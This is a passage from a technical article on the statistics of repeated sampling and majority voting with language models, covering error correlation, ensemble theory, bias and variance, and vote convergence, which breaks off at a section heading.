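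This advice assumes that the questions represent a larger population. Wang points out that sometimes they don't, as with a driving test whose full list of questions is public. Someone who cares only about those questions can ignore the variance between them. The ceiling of 1/r then no longer applies, and more runs keep improving the estimate's precision.

When two models answer the same questions, a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels when their scores are subtracted. Wang found that run-to-run variation typically made up most of the remaining variation, which makes repeated runs useful. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing the models without matching their results by question could reliably detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Comparing them question by question lowered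 this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowered it to between 2 and 4.

### Why the effective number doesn't decide a vote

A vote over 40 samples with an effective number of 2.6 is still better than a vote over two or three. A vote concerns one question at a time, and on one question the 40 samples are independent, so the model's most common answer is as clear from them as from any 40 independent draws.

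The effective number of samples is a poor guide to the accuracy of a majority vote, as two tests made up of yes-or-no questions show. On the first test, the model has a success rate of 0.6 on half the questions and 1.0 on the other half. On the second, it has a success rate of 0.4 on a fifth of the questions and 0.9 on the rest. On both tests, average accuracy is 0.8 and the variance in success rate between questions is 0.04, so the error correlation is 0.25 and the effective number of samples cannot exceed four. With enough samples, a majority vote gets every question right on the first test, because every success rate is above one half. It gets only 80% right on the second, because the success rate on the other 20% is below one half, so more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win.

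*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves the general result for majority votes. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that the shared success rate is below one half (leaving aside exact ties). The correlation determines how much the share of correct votes varies across random questions, and Aksu uses the effective number only for that. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes, as in the 200-step calculation. The result on the hard questions in the 0.9 and 0.3 example therefore depends on how the wrong answers are spread.

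### A correlation that could not have come out differently

Confusing the two kinds of independence can lead to a wrong conclusion from sound data. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, describes an entry to the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize, a competition with 50 olympiad-level problems. The entry took a vote over several attempts at each problem. To explain why giving the attempts different prompts had not helped, Nitarach estimated the correlation between attempts separately for each problem. If v of the N attempts at a problem were correct, the estimate was

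[ v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − (v/N)² ] / [ (v/N)(1 − v/N) ]

The first term is the proportion of pairs of attempts in which both were correct. The second is the proportion expected if the attempts were independent and the success rate were exactly v/N. Nitarach left out problems on which all or none of the attempts were correct, because the formula then divides zero by zero. That left 19 estimates from four models, all negative. Nitarach concluded that there was "no correlation headroom" for different prompts to exploit.

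The estimates would have been negative whatever the models had done. The top line of the formula simplifies as follows:

v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − v²/N²

= (v/N) × [ (v − 1)/(N − 1) − v/N ]

= (v/N) × [ −(N − v) / (N(N − 1)) ]

= −(v/N)(1 − v/N) / (N − 1)

Dividing by the denominator, (v/N)(1 − v/N), leaves −1/(N − 1). The number of correct attempts cancels out, so the estimate is always −0.5 for three attempts, −0.25 for five, −0.167 for seven, −0.143 for eight, −0.1 for eleven and −0.067 for sixteen. All 19 published values are on this list. Nitarach recognised that −0.5 was the lowest value possible with three attempts, but took it as confirmation that the correlation was negative, when it was the only value possible.

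The negative sign comes from comparing a set of results with its own average. If four of eight attempts are correct, setting aside one correct attempt leaves three correct among the other seven, which is less than half. This happens however the attempts were produced. If a programming error had made four of the eight attempts exact copies of the other four, the formula would still give −0.143. Putting that value into the formula for the effective number of samples, which Nitarach also uses, gives 8 divided by zero.

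Nitarach's explanation was that wrong answers scatter over many different values. That may well be true, but the formula uses only whether each attempt was right or wrong, so it can't show scatter. Another warning sign is that, by de Finetti's theorem, interchangeable attempts can't be negatively correlated if the series could continue indefinitely.

Using different prompts can help even though the correlation between attempts at a single problem should be about zero, since the attempts are separate random draws. Suppose one prompt has a 0.9 chance of solving any algebra problem and a 0.3 chance of solving any geometry problem, another has the reverse, and half the problems are of each kind. Suppose also that all runs are independent once the problem is fixed. Two runs with the first prompt both fail on 25% of random problems. If each prompt is run once, both runs fail on only 7%, because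 the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 on either kind of problem.

Popov and Littlewood describe the general form of this result, which researchers developed for programs written by different methods. It replaces the variance of f in Eckhardt and Lee's equation with the covariance between the two methods' failure probabilities. When the covariance is negative, as it is here (0.07 − 0.16 = −0.09), the two fail together less often than independence would predict. Real prompts are unlikely to complement each other this well. Nitarach's competition scores with mixed prompts are separate evidence on whether prompts complement each other, and the mistake in the formula doesn't affect those scores.

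### Estimating the correlation properly

We can repair the formula by averaging the proportion of pairs in which both attempts are correct, the same count Wang uses, over many questions and comparing it with the square of the average accuracy over all of them. In the example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, this proportion averages 0.45. Subtracting 0.36, the square of 0.6, and dividing by 0.24 gives the correct value, 0.375.

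Bay and Yearick also give a sound method based on many questions, but in the same passage they cite Nitarach's report for the claim that sampling at a high temperature largely removes the correlation between a model's errors. Errors within a question are already uncorrelated, so temperature can't remove any correlation there. It can change the correlation across questions by changing the success rates. When Wang compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, differences between questions accounted for more of the noise at temperature 0.2, and differences between runs accounted for more at 0.8.

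Even with many questions, too few runs on each can bias the estimated correlation upwards. Mustahsan and colleagues calculated the variance between questions from the observed average on each one. With only two runs, luck can make a question look easier or harder than it is, and this adds to the calculated variance. For GPT-4o on the easiest level of GAIA, the estimated correlation fell steadily from 0.648 with two runs per question to 0.561 with 64. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean, but the bias in the calculation is enough to explain it. If the true correlation is 0.56, two runs per question should give an estimate of about 0.64.

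Wang removes this bias by subtracting the variance that chance differences between runs would produce. The correction matters most when comparing two models, because the variance between questions is then small. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with five runs per question. The uncorrected estimate of the variance between questions was still off by about 70% when Wang increased the number of questions to 2,000 by resampling.

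## What classical ensemble theory predicts for samples of one model

Classical ensemble theory, which long predates voting among a language model's answers, describes which part of the error is removed by averaging predictors and which part remains. The same mathematics applies to repeated samples from one language model. However, the members of a classical ensemble are trained differently, so combining them can remove errors that resampling one model can't.

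### What each method varies

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm has learned from past cases. A hospital might train one on old records to predict which patients will have to come back. Trees are unstable: changing a few records can produce quite a different tree. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, uses this instability. It builds many training sets by drawing at random from the original records, with repeats allowed, then trains a tree on each set and averages the predictions. A random forest adds more randomness by letting each tree choose only among random subsets of the available facts, such as age or blood pressure.

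A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks with the same design. Each starts from different random weights and usually trains on the examples in a different order. Boosting trains predictors one after another and gives extra weight to the cases that earlier ones got wrong.

All four methods produce several different trained predictors, whereas forty samples from one language model come from the same weights and differ only in the random draws. The closest classical method is Monte Carlo dropout, which trains one network and switches off a random selection of its units for each prediction. But dropout changes the network's calculation, while sampling from a language model only draws from the probabilities the full network computes.

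Suppose a developer could train a language model many times with different random choices, and the resulting models would, on average, put the height of a 305-metre tower at 290 metres. The one model the developer actually trained gives an average of 280 metres, and in one run it answers 310. That answer's error of +5 metres is the sum of −15 metres common to all the training runs, −10 metres from this particular training run, and +30 metres from random sampling. Averaging many samples from this model removes only the sampling error, so the average approaches 280. An average over many separately trained models would approach 290.

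How much a classical ensemble gains depends on how differently its members were trained. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2022) compared pairs of image classifiers with similar accuracy. The two classifiers' errors were most similar when they differed only in their random starting weights, and least similar when they were trained on different datasets. Combining a standard network with 76.5% accuracy and a very differently trained one with 75.5% raised accuracy to 83.4%.

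*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that a single larger image classifier could perform almost identically to an ensemble of smaller ones. The two also tended to improve predictions for the same images.

### How much an average can remove

Suppose N predictors each have a variance of σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of their average is

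ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N

The variance of an average of predictors follows from the same count of variances and covariances as the effective number of samples. Adding predictors shrinks only the part of that variance that is divided by N, the number of predictors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten predictors cut the variance to 55% of a single predictor's, and no number of predictors can cut it below 50%. Designers of classical ensembles therefore try to lower the correlation. A random forest does this by limiting the input features each tree can use, though this can make individual trees worse.

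Samples of one language model on a fixed question are independent, so ρ is zero and the variance of their average falls towards zero as N grows. The bias remains, which is the distance between the model's average answer and the truth. For an average of N samples,

expected squared error = bias² + variance / N

In the tower example the bias is 25 metres. If single answers also have a standard deviation of 25 metres, the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 35 metres for one sample, 25.3 metres for an average of forty, and still 25 metres for an average of a million.

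Most textbooks define "bias" and "variance" slightly differently, measuring variance over repeated trainings. Under that definition, the 10 metres that came from the particular training run would count towards variance, but for someone who can only resample a finished model, they are part of the bias.

### Krogh and Vedelsby's decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between disagreement and the benefit of averaging. Write f_i for the individual predictions, m for their mean and y for the true value. Each error can be split in two:

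f_i − y = (f_i − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the predictions gives three terms. One of them contains the average of f_i − m, which is zero because m is the mean. Rearranging the rest gives

(m − y)² = average of (f_i − y)² − average of (f_i − m)²

The squared error of the average prediction equals the average squared error of the individual predictions minus their variance. This holds for any set of numbers, whether or not they are independent.

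Suppose three runs of a model give a bill chances of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of passing, and it passes, so y = 1. The squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, and their mean is 0.117. The average forecast is 0.7, and its squared error is 0.090. The difference, 0.027, equals the spread of the forecasts, which is the mean of their squared distances (0.2, 0 and 0.2 before squaring) from 0.7. The run that forecast 0.9 had a smaller error than the average forecast, but nobody could have known in advance which run to pick.

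If the bill fails, the average squared error is 0.517 and the squared error of the mean is 0.490. The improvement is again 0.027, because the spread doesn't depend on the outcome. We can therefore calculate how much averaging will help before knowing the outcome, but not how accurate the average will be. The average squared error is never smaller than the spread, so forecasts that disagree widely must have large errors on average, but forecasts that agree closely may still all be wrong in the same way. Krogh and Vedelsby observe that a strongly biased ensemble has little spread, and its average is hardly better than its members.

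They also remark that a million identical networks provide no more information than one. Repeated samples from a language model do provide more information than one sample, but their average approaches a fixed number, like the output of one classical network. In this sense, a language model counts as only one member of a classical ensemble, however many times it is sampled.

Disagreement lowers the ensemble's error in the decomposition, but increasing it can also make the individual members less accurate. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to reproduce a simple wave from 200 examples, withholding a different 40 from each to make them disagree. The networks' averaged output was as accurate as when every network saw all 200, so the extra disagreement only made up for the lost training data. Similarly, raising a language model's temperature makes its answers more varied but can also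 make each one worse.

### Why averages are safe and votes are not

Squared error is a convex measure, which means that the error of a weighted average of two predictions is never greater than the same weighted average of their errors. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, show that under any convex measure, adding a member to an ensemble never makes its average prediction worse in expectation. The result assumes that the members are interchangeable, so their order carries no information. Independent samples of one model meet this condition, but boosted predictors don't, because each depends on the earlier ones.

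Adding the Kth sample to the average reduces expected squared error by (1 − ρ)σ² / (K(K − 1)). The second sample therefore provides half of the improvement that averaging can bring, the third a sixth, and the tenth about 1%.

Adding a prediction can make an average worse if the predictions are not interchangeable. Mattei and Garreau give the example of two independent predictions, each with variance σ², and a third that copies one of them. Averaging the two independent predictions gives a variance of σ²/2, but including the copy raises it to 5σ²/9 because the copied prediction counts twice. A program that accidentally reuses a random seed for one of three runs would cause the same problem.

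Scoring answers as right or wrong is not convex, so the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions, with a success rate of 0.6 on one and 0.4 on the other. The table compares the accuracy of a majority vote with the squared error of the average, counting right answers as 1, wrong answers as 0, and the truth as 1.

| Samples | Majority right (success rate 0.6) | Squared error (0.6) | Majority right (success rate 0.4) | Squared error (0.4) |
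|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.40 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.24 | 35% | 0.44 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.17 | 15% | 0.37 |

More samples reduce the squared error on both questions because the average fluctuates less around the success rate. A vote rounds that average to 0 or 1, so on the harder question, where a single sample has a 40% chance of being right, voting removes most of that chance.

Mattei and Garreau found the same pattern when they used Monte Carlo dropout to classify images of skin lesions as melanoma or as a harmless growth. As they added predictions to the ensemble, overall accuracy showed no clear trend. It rose on images where the ensemble's eventual answer was right and fell on those where it was wrong. A convex measure of error, based on the probability the ensemble assigned to the right answer, improved on both groups.

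However, averaging guarantees only that the error will be no larger than the average error of the individual guesses. If one of ten guesses at a town's population is a thousand times too high and the other nine are roughly right, the average will be about a hundred times too high, which is far worse than nine of the guesses.

### The crowd within

The psychologists Vul and Pashler reported in 2008 that averaging one person's repeated guesses also improved accuracy, an effect they called "the crowd within". Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) point out in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* that this helps less than averaging estimates from different people. That fits the theory, since someone who believes a country is much larger than it is will bring that belief to every guess. Herzog and Hertwig later found a larger gain when people reconsidered the question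 from a different premise.

Fresh runs of a language model are more independent than a person's repeated guesses, because a person may remember the first guess and stay close to it. Estimates requested in a single reply lose this advantage. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) notes that five estimates from a single call depend on one another, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context.

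Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, tested the idea on "guesstimation" questions, such as how many marbles fill a one-cup measure. They paired three kinds of small object with five containers to make 15 questions, and found the true numbers by filling the containers by hand. For each question they drew 30 samples at temperature 1 and also took a greedy answer. The table gives the average error as a multiple of the true number, so 0.5 means an error of 50%.

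| Source of guesses | Median | Most common guess | Mean | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.49 | 1.40 | 4,556 | 29.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.82 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |

For two of these models, a few extremely large guesses badly distorted the mean but had little effect on the median. GPT-4's guesses were less erratic, so it gained almost nothing from the median. Its score of 1.00 is also poor, because a program that answered zero to every question would get the same score. The median reduces the effect of wild guesses, but it can't correct an estimate that is too high in most runs.

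Forecasts showed the same limit. When Chuang and colleagues asked models to predict Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each American state in 2024, the median gave the most accurate results but still favoured the Democrats overall. In a smaller test on the 2025 German election, the median helped less consistently.

Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, ran a similar test with newer models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that combining estimates from one model or from several lowered the average percentage error by up to 37 points. They used only eight tasks, so one badly overestimated quantity could account for much of the drop.

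Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the limit more directly, using 2.51 million answers from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their main test was a set of 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low count as equally wrong. For each question, they separated a model's average error from how much its individual answers varied around their average.

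The deviations of different samples were almost uncorrelated, as independent sampling implies. But for the median model, 90.6% of the error variance came from differences in average error between questions. Averaging thirty samples therefore reduced the typical error by only 1.7% for the median model and 5.4% at best. If the same answers had been unbiased on every question, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

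Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.8 or 1.0 changed the error of the average by at most about 1%. The models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the crossover at around two million. This pattern explained only about 17% of the question-level variance, so a general correction for size would leave most of that variance.

The results differ from those of Chuang and colleagues largely because the two studies measured errors differently. A guess a thousand times too high counts as an error of 3 when measured in powers of ten, but as 999 when the error is divided by the true number. Removing a few such guesses therefore reduces the error modestly on the first scale and hugely on the second. When Fortuna and Bertalanič repeated their test on the 15 container questions with 14 models, the median reduction in error was only 2.1%, although one model's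 error fell by 21.7%. Their models were fairly small and ran with reasoning modes turned off, so bias may account for a different share of the error in current reasoning models.

### *The Hot Mess of AI*

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the error of reasoning models is variance. They studied this for safety reasons, since an AI system that consistently pursues the wrong goal poses a different danger from one that fails erratically. They associated consistent failures with bias and erratic ones with variance.

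The experiments kept each model fixed and drew at least 30 samples per question. On multiple-choice tests, the prompts used ten different sets of worked examples, with three samples for each set, so the variance includes some effect of the prompt. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tests included graduate-level science questions from GPQA, software problems, and questions about AI safety. The main measure, "error-incoherence", is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error.

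Variance can't be treated as a share of the error under right-or-wrong scoring, because it sometimes reduces the error. When the model's most common answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong, any other answer is right. Hägele and colleagues therefore used a score based on the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. They also tried the Brier score, the squared error over the probabilities of all the options.

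Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers split the samples for each question at the median reasoning length and compared the two halves. The longer half had a clearly higher share of variance, although its accuracy was similar. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes the variance, since a run that gets into difficulty may go on for longer. When the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, the share of variance fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4.

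Hägele and colleagues drew 320 samples from o4-mini for every GPQA question, with each sample giving a probability for every option. They averaged these probabilities over groups of up to 32 samples and compared ten non-overlapping groups. The variance fell in proportion to one over the group size, and the bias did not change. Averaging independent samples must give this result, so the test is mainly a check on independence, but it does confirm that the formula for averages describes a commercial reasoning model well.

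The benefit of averaging then depends on how much of the error is variance. Averaging 32 samples removes 58% of a model's squared error if variance makes up 60% of that error, but just under 10% if variance makes up 10%.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that error-incoherence is a misleading measure of how erratic a model is. In their constructed example, a model answers a three-option question nine times. If eight samples are right and one is wrong, error-incoherence is 1.000, the maximum. If eight samples give the same wrong answer and one is right, it is only 0.125.

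The cause is how the logarithmic score combines samples. When each sample is a single letter, the calculation gives that letter a probability of almost 1 and replaces the zeros for the other letters with about 10^−12. It then takes the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities across the samples. With eight votes for A and one for B, A gets about 0.05 and B about 2 × 10^−11, so after rescaling A has a probability of almost exactly 1. If A is correct, the bias is almost zero and the whole error, however small, counts as variance.

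The Brier score has the same problem. If the model gives only two different answers to a question and has a success rate of p, its expected error is 2(1 − p) and its variance is 2p(1 − p). Variance therefore makes up a fraction p of the expected error, so a model that is right more often looks more incoherent.

The incoherence score can distort comparisons between models. Suppose a small model is right in eight of nine samples on each of 50 questions and gives the same wrong answer every time on another 50. Its score is about 0.10. If a larger model does the same on the first 50 questions but always solves 40 of the others, its score rises to about 0.36, although it is no less consistent on any question. Hägele and colleagues reported that larger models were often more incoherent on the hardest questions, though they called that trend noisy. Graham and colleagues re-analysed the data for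 three families of models with four other measures, including how often two samples disagree. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model in each family than for the smallest.

The objection has less force against the finding about reasoning length. Accuracy was lower on the questions with longer reasoning, which should have lowered the score, but the score rose. Most of the models in that comparison also gave probabilities for every option instead of a single letter. Critics have also questioned the broader conclusion. A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that a model with tiny errors can still score as highly incoherent, so the score is little evidence of whether the model would pursue a harmful goal consistently.

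The share of variance is still useful for deciding whether to average more samples, provided it is calculated with the Brier score. If a model answers a question correctly in eight of nine samples and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the share is 89%. Averaging many samples would remove 89% of the squared error, because nearly all of it comes from the occasional wrong draw.

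## When voting over samples finds the right answer

As the number of samples grows, a plurality vote settles on the answer that the model is most likely to give. The chance of a correct result therefore approaches 100% if that answer is right and zero if it is wrong.

By the law of large numbers, the share of samples that give a particular answer approaches the probability of that answer as the number of samples grows, so the most probable answer eventually has the most votes (unless two answers tie exactly for first place). Bay and Yearick conclude that the accuracy of voting on a whole test approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Accuracy on a whole test can rise steadily as samples are added, if the questions that gain outweigh those that lose. Roitman states the more common view that accuracy "improves monotonically" with the number of samples,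 but this is false for every question on which a wrong answer is the most probable.

### Many routes to one answer

The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains of thought that end in it, which *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) writes as

P(a) = Σ_r P(r, a)

where r runs over every possible chain and a is the answer. Voting estimates this sum without anyone having to list the chains.

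Suppose three correct chains each have a probability of 0.10, and one flawed chain has a probability of 0.14. The remaining 0.56 is divided among thousands of rare chains that end in different wrong numbers. The flawed chain is the most likely single chain, but the right answer has a total probability of 0.30 and wins the vote.

Power Sampling favours chains that are already likely by raising the probability of every complete chain to some power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With a power of four, each correct chain in the example gets 0.0001 before rescaling, the flawed chain gets 0.00038, and the rare chains get almost nothing. After rescaling, the right answer has a probability of 0.44 and the wrong one 0.56. A single sample is now more likely to be right than before, but a vote will converge on the wrong answer.

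In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this effect in real models. When they used a power of four, the accuracy of an eight-sample vote fell in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In the case they analysed most closely, the probability of a correct answer rose, but the probability of the strongest wrong answer rose more.

### How quickly the vote settles

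Let p be the probability of the right answer and q the probability of one particular wrong answer. Each sample increases the right answer's lead by 1 with probability p, reduces it by 1 with probability q, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For any number x above 1, the quantity x^(−lead) is at least 1 whenever the lead is zero or negative. Its expected value is therefore at least as large as the probability that the wrong answer has caught up. After N independent samples, that expected value is

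[1 − p − q + p/x + qx]^N

If p is larger than q, this is smallest when x = √(p/q), which gives

P(wrong answer catches up) ≤ [1 − (√p − √q)²]^N

The probability that the vote fails is at most the sum of this bound over all the wrong answers. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a slightly looser version, with exp(−N(√p − √q)²) for each wrong answer. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) also gives a simpler form. If there are m possible answers and the right one's probability is Δ higher than that of the most likely wrong one, the vote fails with probability at most (m − 1) exp(−NΔ²/2).

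The error therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, but the rate depends heavily on how far the right answer's probability exceeds that of the next most likely answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.60 and the only other likely answer has 0.30, about 50 samples are enough for the right answer to win 99% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.30, it takes about 1,400. So when two answers are almost equally likely, chance can still decide a vote over 40 samples.

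The same calculation applies when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues show that the probability of a correct vote then falls exponentially as the number of samples grows.

A user doesn't have to fix the number of samples in advance. *CITE* (2026) presents a test that can stop as soon as the evidence shows that a chosen answer is the model's most common one, while keeping the risk of a false claim below a set level. Li and Long point out that an answer certified as the most common may still be wrong.

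### Two options and many options

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote if the jurors decide independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half. If that probability is below one half, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

The threshold of one half comes from having only two possible answers. With more options, the right answer only has to be more common than any other answer. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives an extreme case where an answer in 20% of the samples wins because the other 80% all differ.

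In the earlier test, the model's success rate was 0.9 on the easy half of the questions and 0.3 on the hard half. Suppose first that every question has two options. A vote over three samples is right if at least two of them are, which has a probability of p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is the success rate for one sample. That is 0.972 on an easy question and 0.216 on a hard one, so voting lowers average accuracy from 60% to 59.4%.

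Now suppose that each hard question has ten wrong answers, each with a probability of 0.07, and nothing else changes. Three samples on a hard question can now include one right answer and two different wrong ones. Breaking that three-way tie at random gives the right answer a one-in-three chance of winning, which raises its total chance to 0.348. The table shows how the two cases diverge.

| Samples | Hard questions, one wrong answer | Whole test | Hard questions, ten wrong answers | Whole test |
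|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 59.4% | 34.8% | 66.0% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 53.9% | 66.3% | 83.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The error correlation is 0.375 in both cases, even though voting with enough samples gets every question right in one case and only half of them in the other.

In practice, a model's wrong answers often differ enough from one another that the correct answer can win the vote without a majority. In the log of 500 competition problems that Bay and Yearick analysed, the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. Voting still got 45% right, and had roughly reached that level by 64 samples. So on more than half of the problems that voting solved, most individual samples were wrong.

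The collision rate measures how concentrated the mistakes are. It is the probability that two wrong samples for the same question give the same wrong answer. In the example it is 1 on a hard question with a single wrong answer and 0.1 on one with ten. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the estimate is

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

which is the proportion of pairs of wrong samples that match.

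A high collision rate can prevent the right answer from winning the vote in the long run. Let p be the success rate and t the most common wrong answer's share of the wrong samples. With enough samples, the right answer wins if p is greater than (1 − p)t. The true collision rate is the sum of the squared shares of the wrong answers, so it lies between t² and t. When p is 0.3, the right answer wins only if t is below about 0.43. A collision rate below 0.18 guarantees this, and one above 0.43 rules it out. Between those values, the result depends on how the wrong samples are split among the different wrong answers.

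### Voting on every step

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues built a Tower of Hanoi system that held a separate vote on every move. For each move, it drew samples until one answer had k more votes than any other.

To find how reliable this rule is, assume the worst case, in which all the mistakes on a move are the same. Each sample is right with probability p and gives that one wrong answer with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable. Every winning sequence has a mirror image of this kind, so

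P(right answer wins) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]

If the model gets 99% of moves right, the odds that a single sample is right are 99 to 1. When sampling continues until one answer leads by a set number of votes, each vote added to that required lead multiplies the odds of choosing the right answer by 99.

| Required lead (k) | Odds of a correct move | Expected errors in 1,048,575 moves | Average samples per move |
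|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 to 1 | 10,486 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9,801 to 1 | 107 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 970,299 to 1 | 1.08 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 96,059,601 to 1 | 0.011 | 4.08 |

With a lead of three, the chance of finishing the puzzle without an error is about 34%. A lead of four raises it to about 99% and requires one more sample per move. A task 99 times as long would need a lead of five for the same reliability, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

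The researchers used a lead of three and GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. Its error rate was lower than the one in this example, on the order of one move in a thousand for responses of normal length. When they tested it twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it never got the same move wrong in both tests.

The formula assumes that every move is equally hard. If the model got one move right only 60% of the time, a lead of three would still leave a 23% chance of getting that move wrong. If it got the move right 40% of the time, the chance of an error would be 77%, and requiring a lead of four would raise it to 84%. In the full run, one move took 18 rounds of sampling to settle. The run also had more moves whose first two votes were both wrong than would be expected if all moves were equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect in redundant software.

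To reduce such repeated errors, the system discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or didn't follow the required format. The error rate rose to around 10% for responses longer than about 700 tokens. Discarding these responses barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which both of the first two votes were wrong.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers put a correct strategy in every prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Besides the strategy, each call received only the current position and the previous move. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same one-step-at-a-time method as a baseline, explains that discarding the history keeps earlier errors from building up in the context.

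Each move is also short enough for correct answers to match exactly. Two long sequences rarely agree in every detail, so at 99% accuracy, voting on blocks of 1,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves, according to the cost formula in Meyerson and colleagues' paper. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) similarly excludes programming tasks from voting because there is no efficient way to tell whether two programs are equivalent.

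### Losing on most questions while the average rises

On hard science questions, voting can raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on most of the questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models without a reasoning mode, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics with four options each. Compared with a single sample, a vote over 64 samples lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

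Both results are possible because voting can lower accuracy less on a question the model usually gets wrong than it can raise accuracy on one where the right answer is the most common. Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them the model has a success rate of 15%, and voting reduces it to zero. On the other four it has a success rate of 60%, and voting raises it to 100%. Voting makes the result worse on most questions, but average accuracy rises from 33% to 40%. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss on any question was 47 percentage points and the largest gain was 70.

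The figures of 56.6% and 65.7% are weaker evidence about voting than they seem. Bahuguna drew about 64 samples per question, so a vote over 64 used nearly all of them and was either right or wrong. Voting therefore counted as harmful whenever the winning answer was wrong and at least one sample was right. Llama's vote was wrong on 68.7% of the questions, and on almost all of these at least one sample was right. Any model that gets most of a test wrong but occasionally answers each question correctly will produce a similar result.

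Voting would be more useful if we knew in advance which questions to use it on. Bahuguna calculated that using the correct answers to choose the best number of samples for each question could add roughly 10 to 14 percentage points to single-sample accuracy. A practical rule achieved little of this gain. The rule was to draw eight samples, accept their most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise vote over 64. Its accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost the same as voting over 64 every time, but it used only 63% and 71% as many samples.

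These results cover one test and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna tried to add three reasoning models, but one was unavailable from the hosting service and the other two often reached their output limit before answering.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested whether fixed answer probabilities for each question are enough to explain wrong majorities of this kind (*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, 2026). They drew four batches of 32 samples from each of five open-weight models for every question, taking the questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, an American mathematics competition. For each batch, they estimated the model's answer probabilities from the other three batches and simulated independent votes. The simulated wrong majorities were about as large as the real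 ones in all ten combinations of model and test.

For GPT-4.1, the same method reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA Diamond but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 samples came from an existing public dataset that doesn't record the temperature. If the model's settings or version changed between batches, agreement within a batch would be higher than the simulation predicts. Zhang and colleagues found that allowing for differences between batches more than accounted for the gap.

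### The same weights with reasoning on and off

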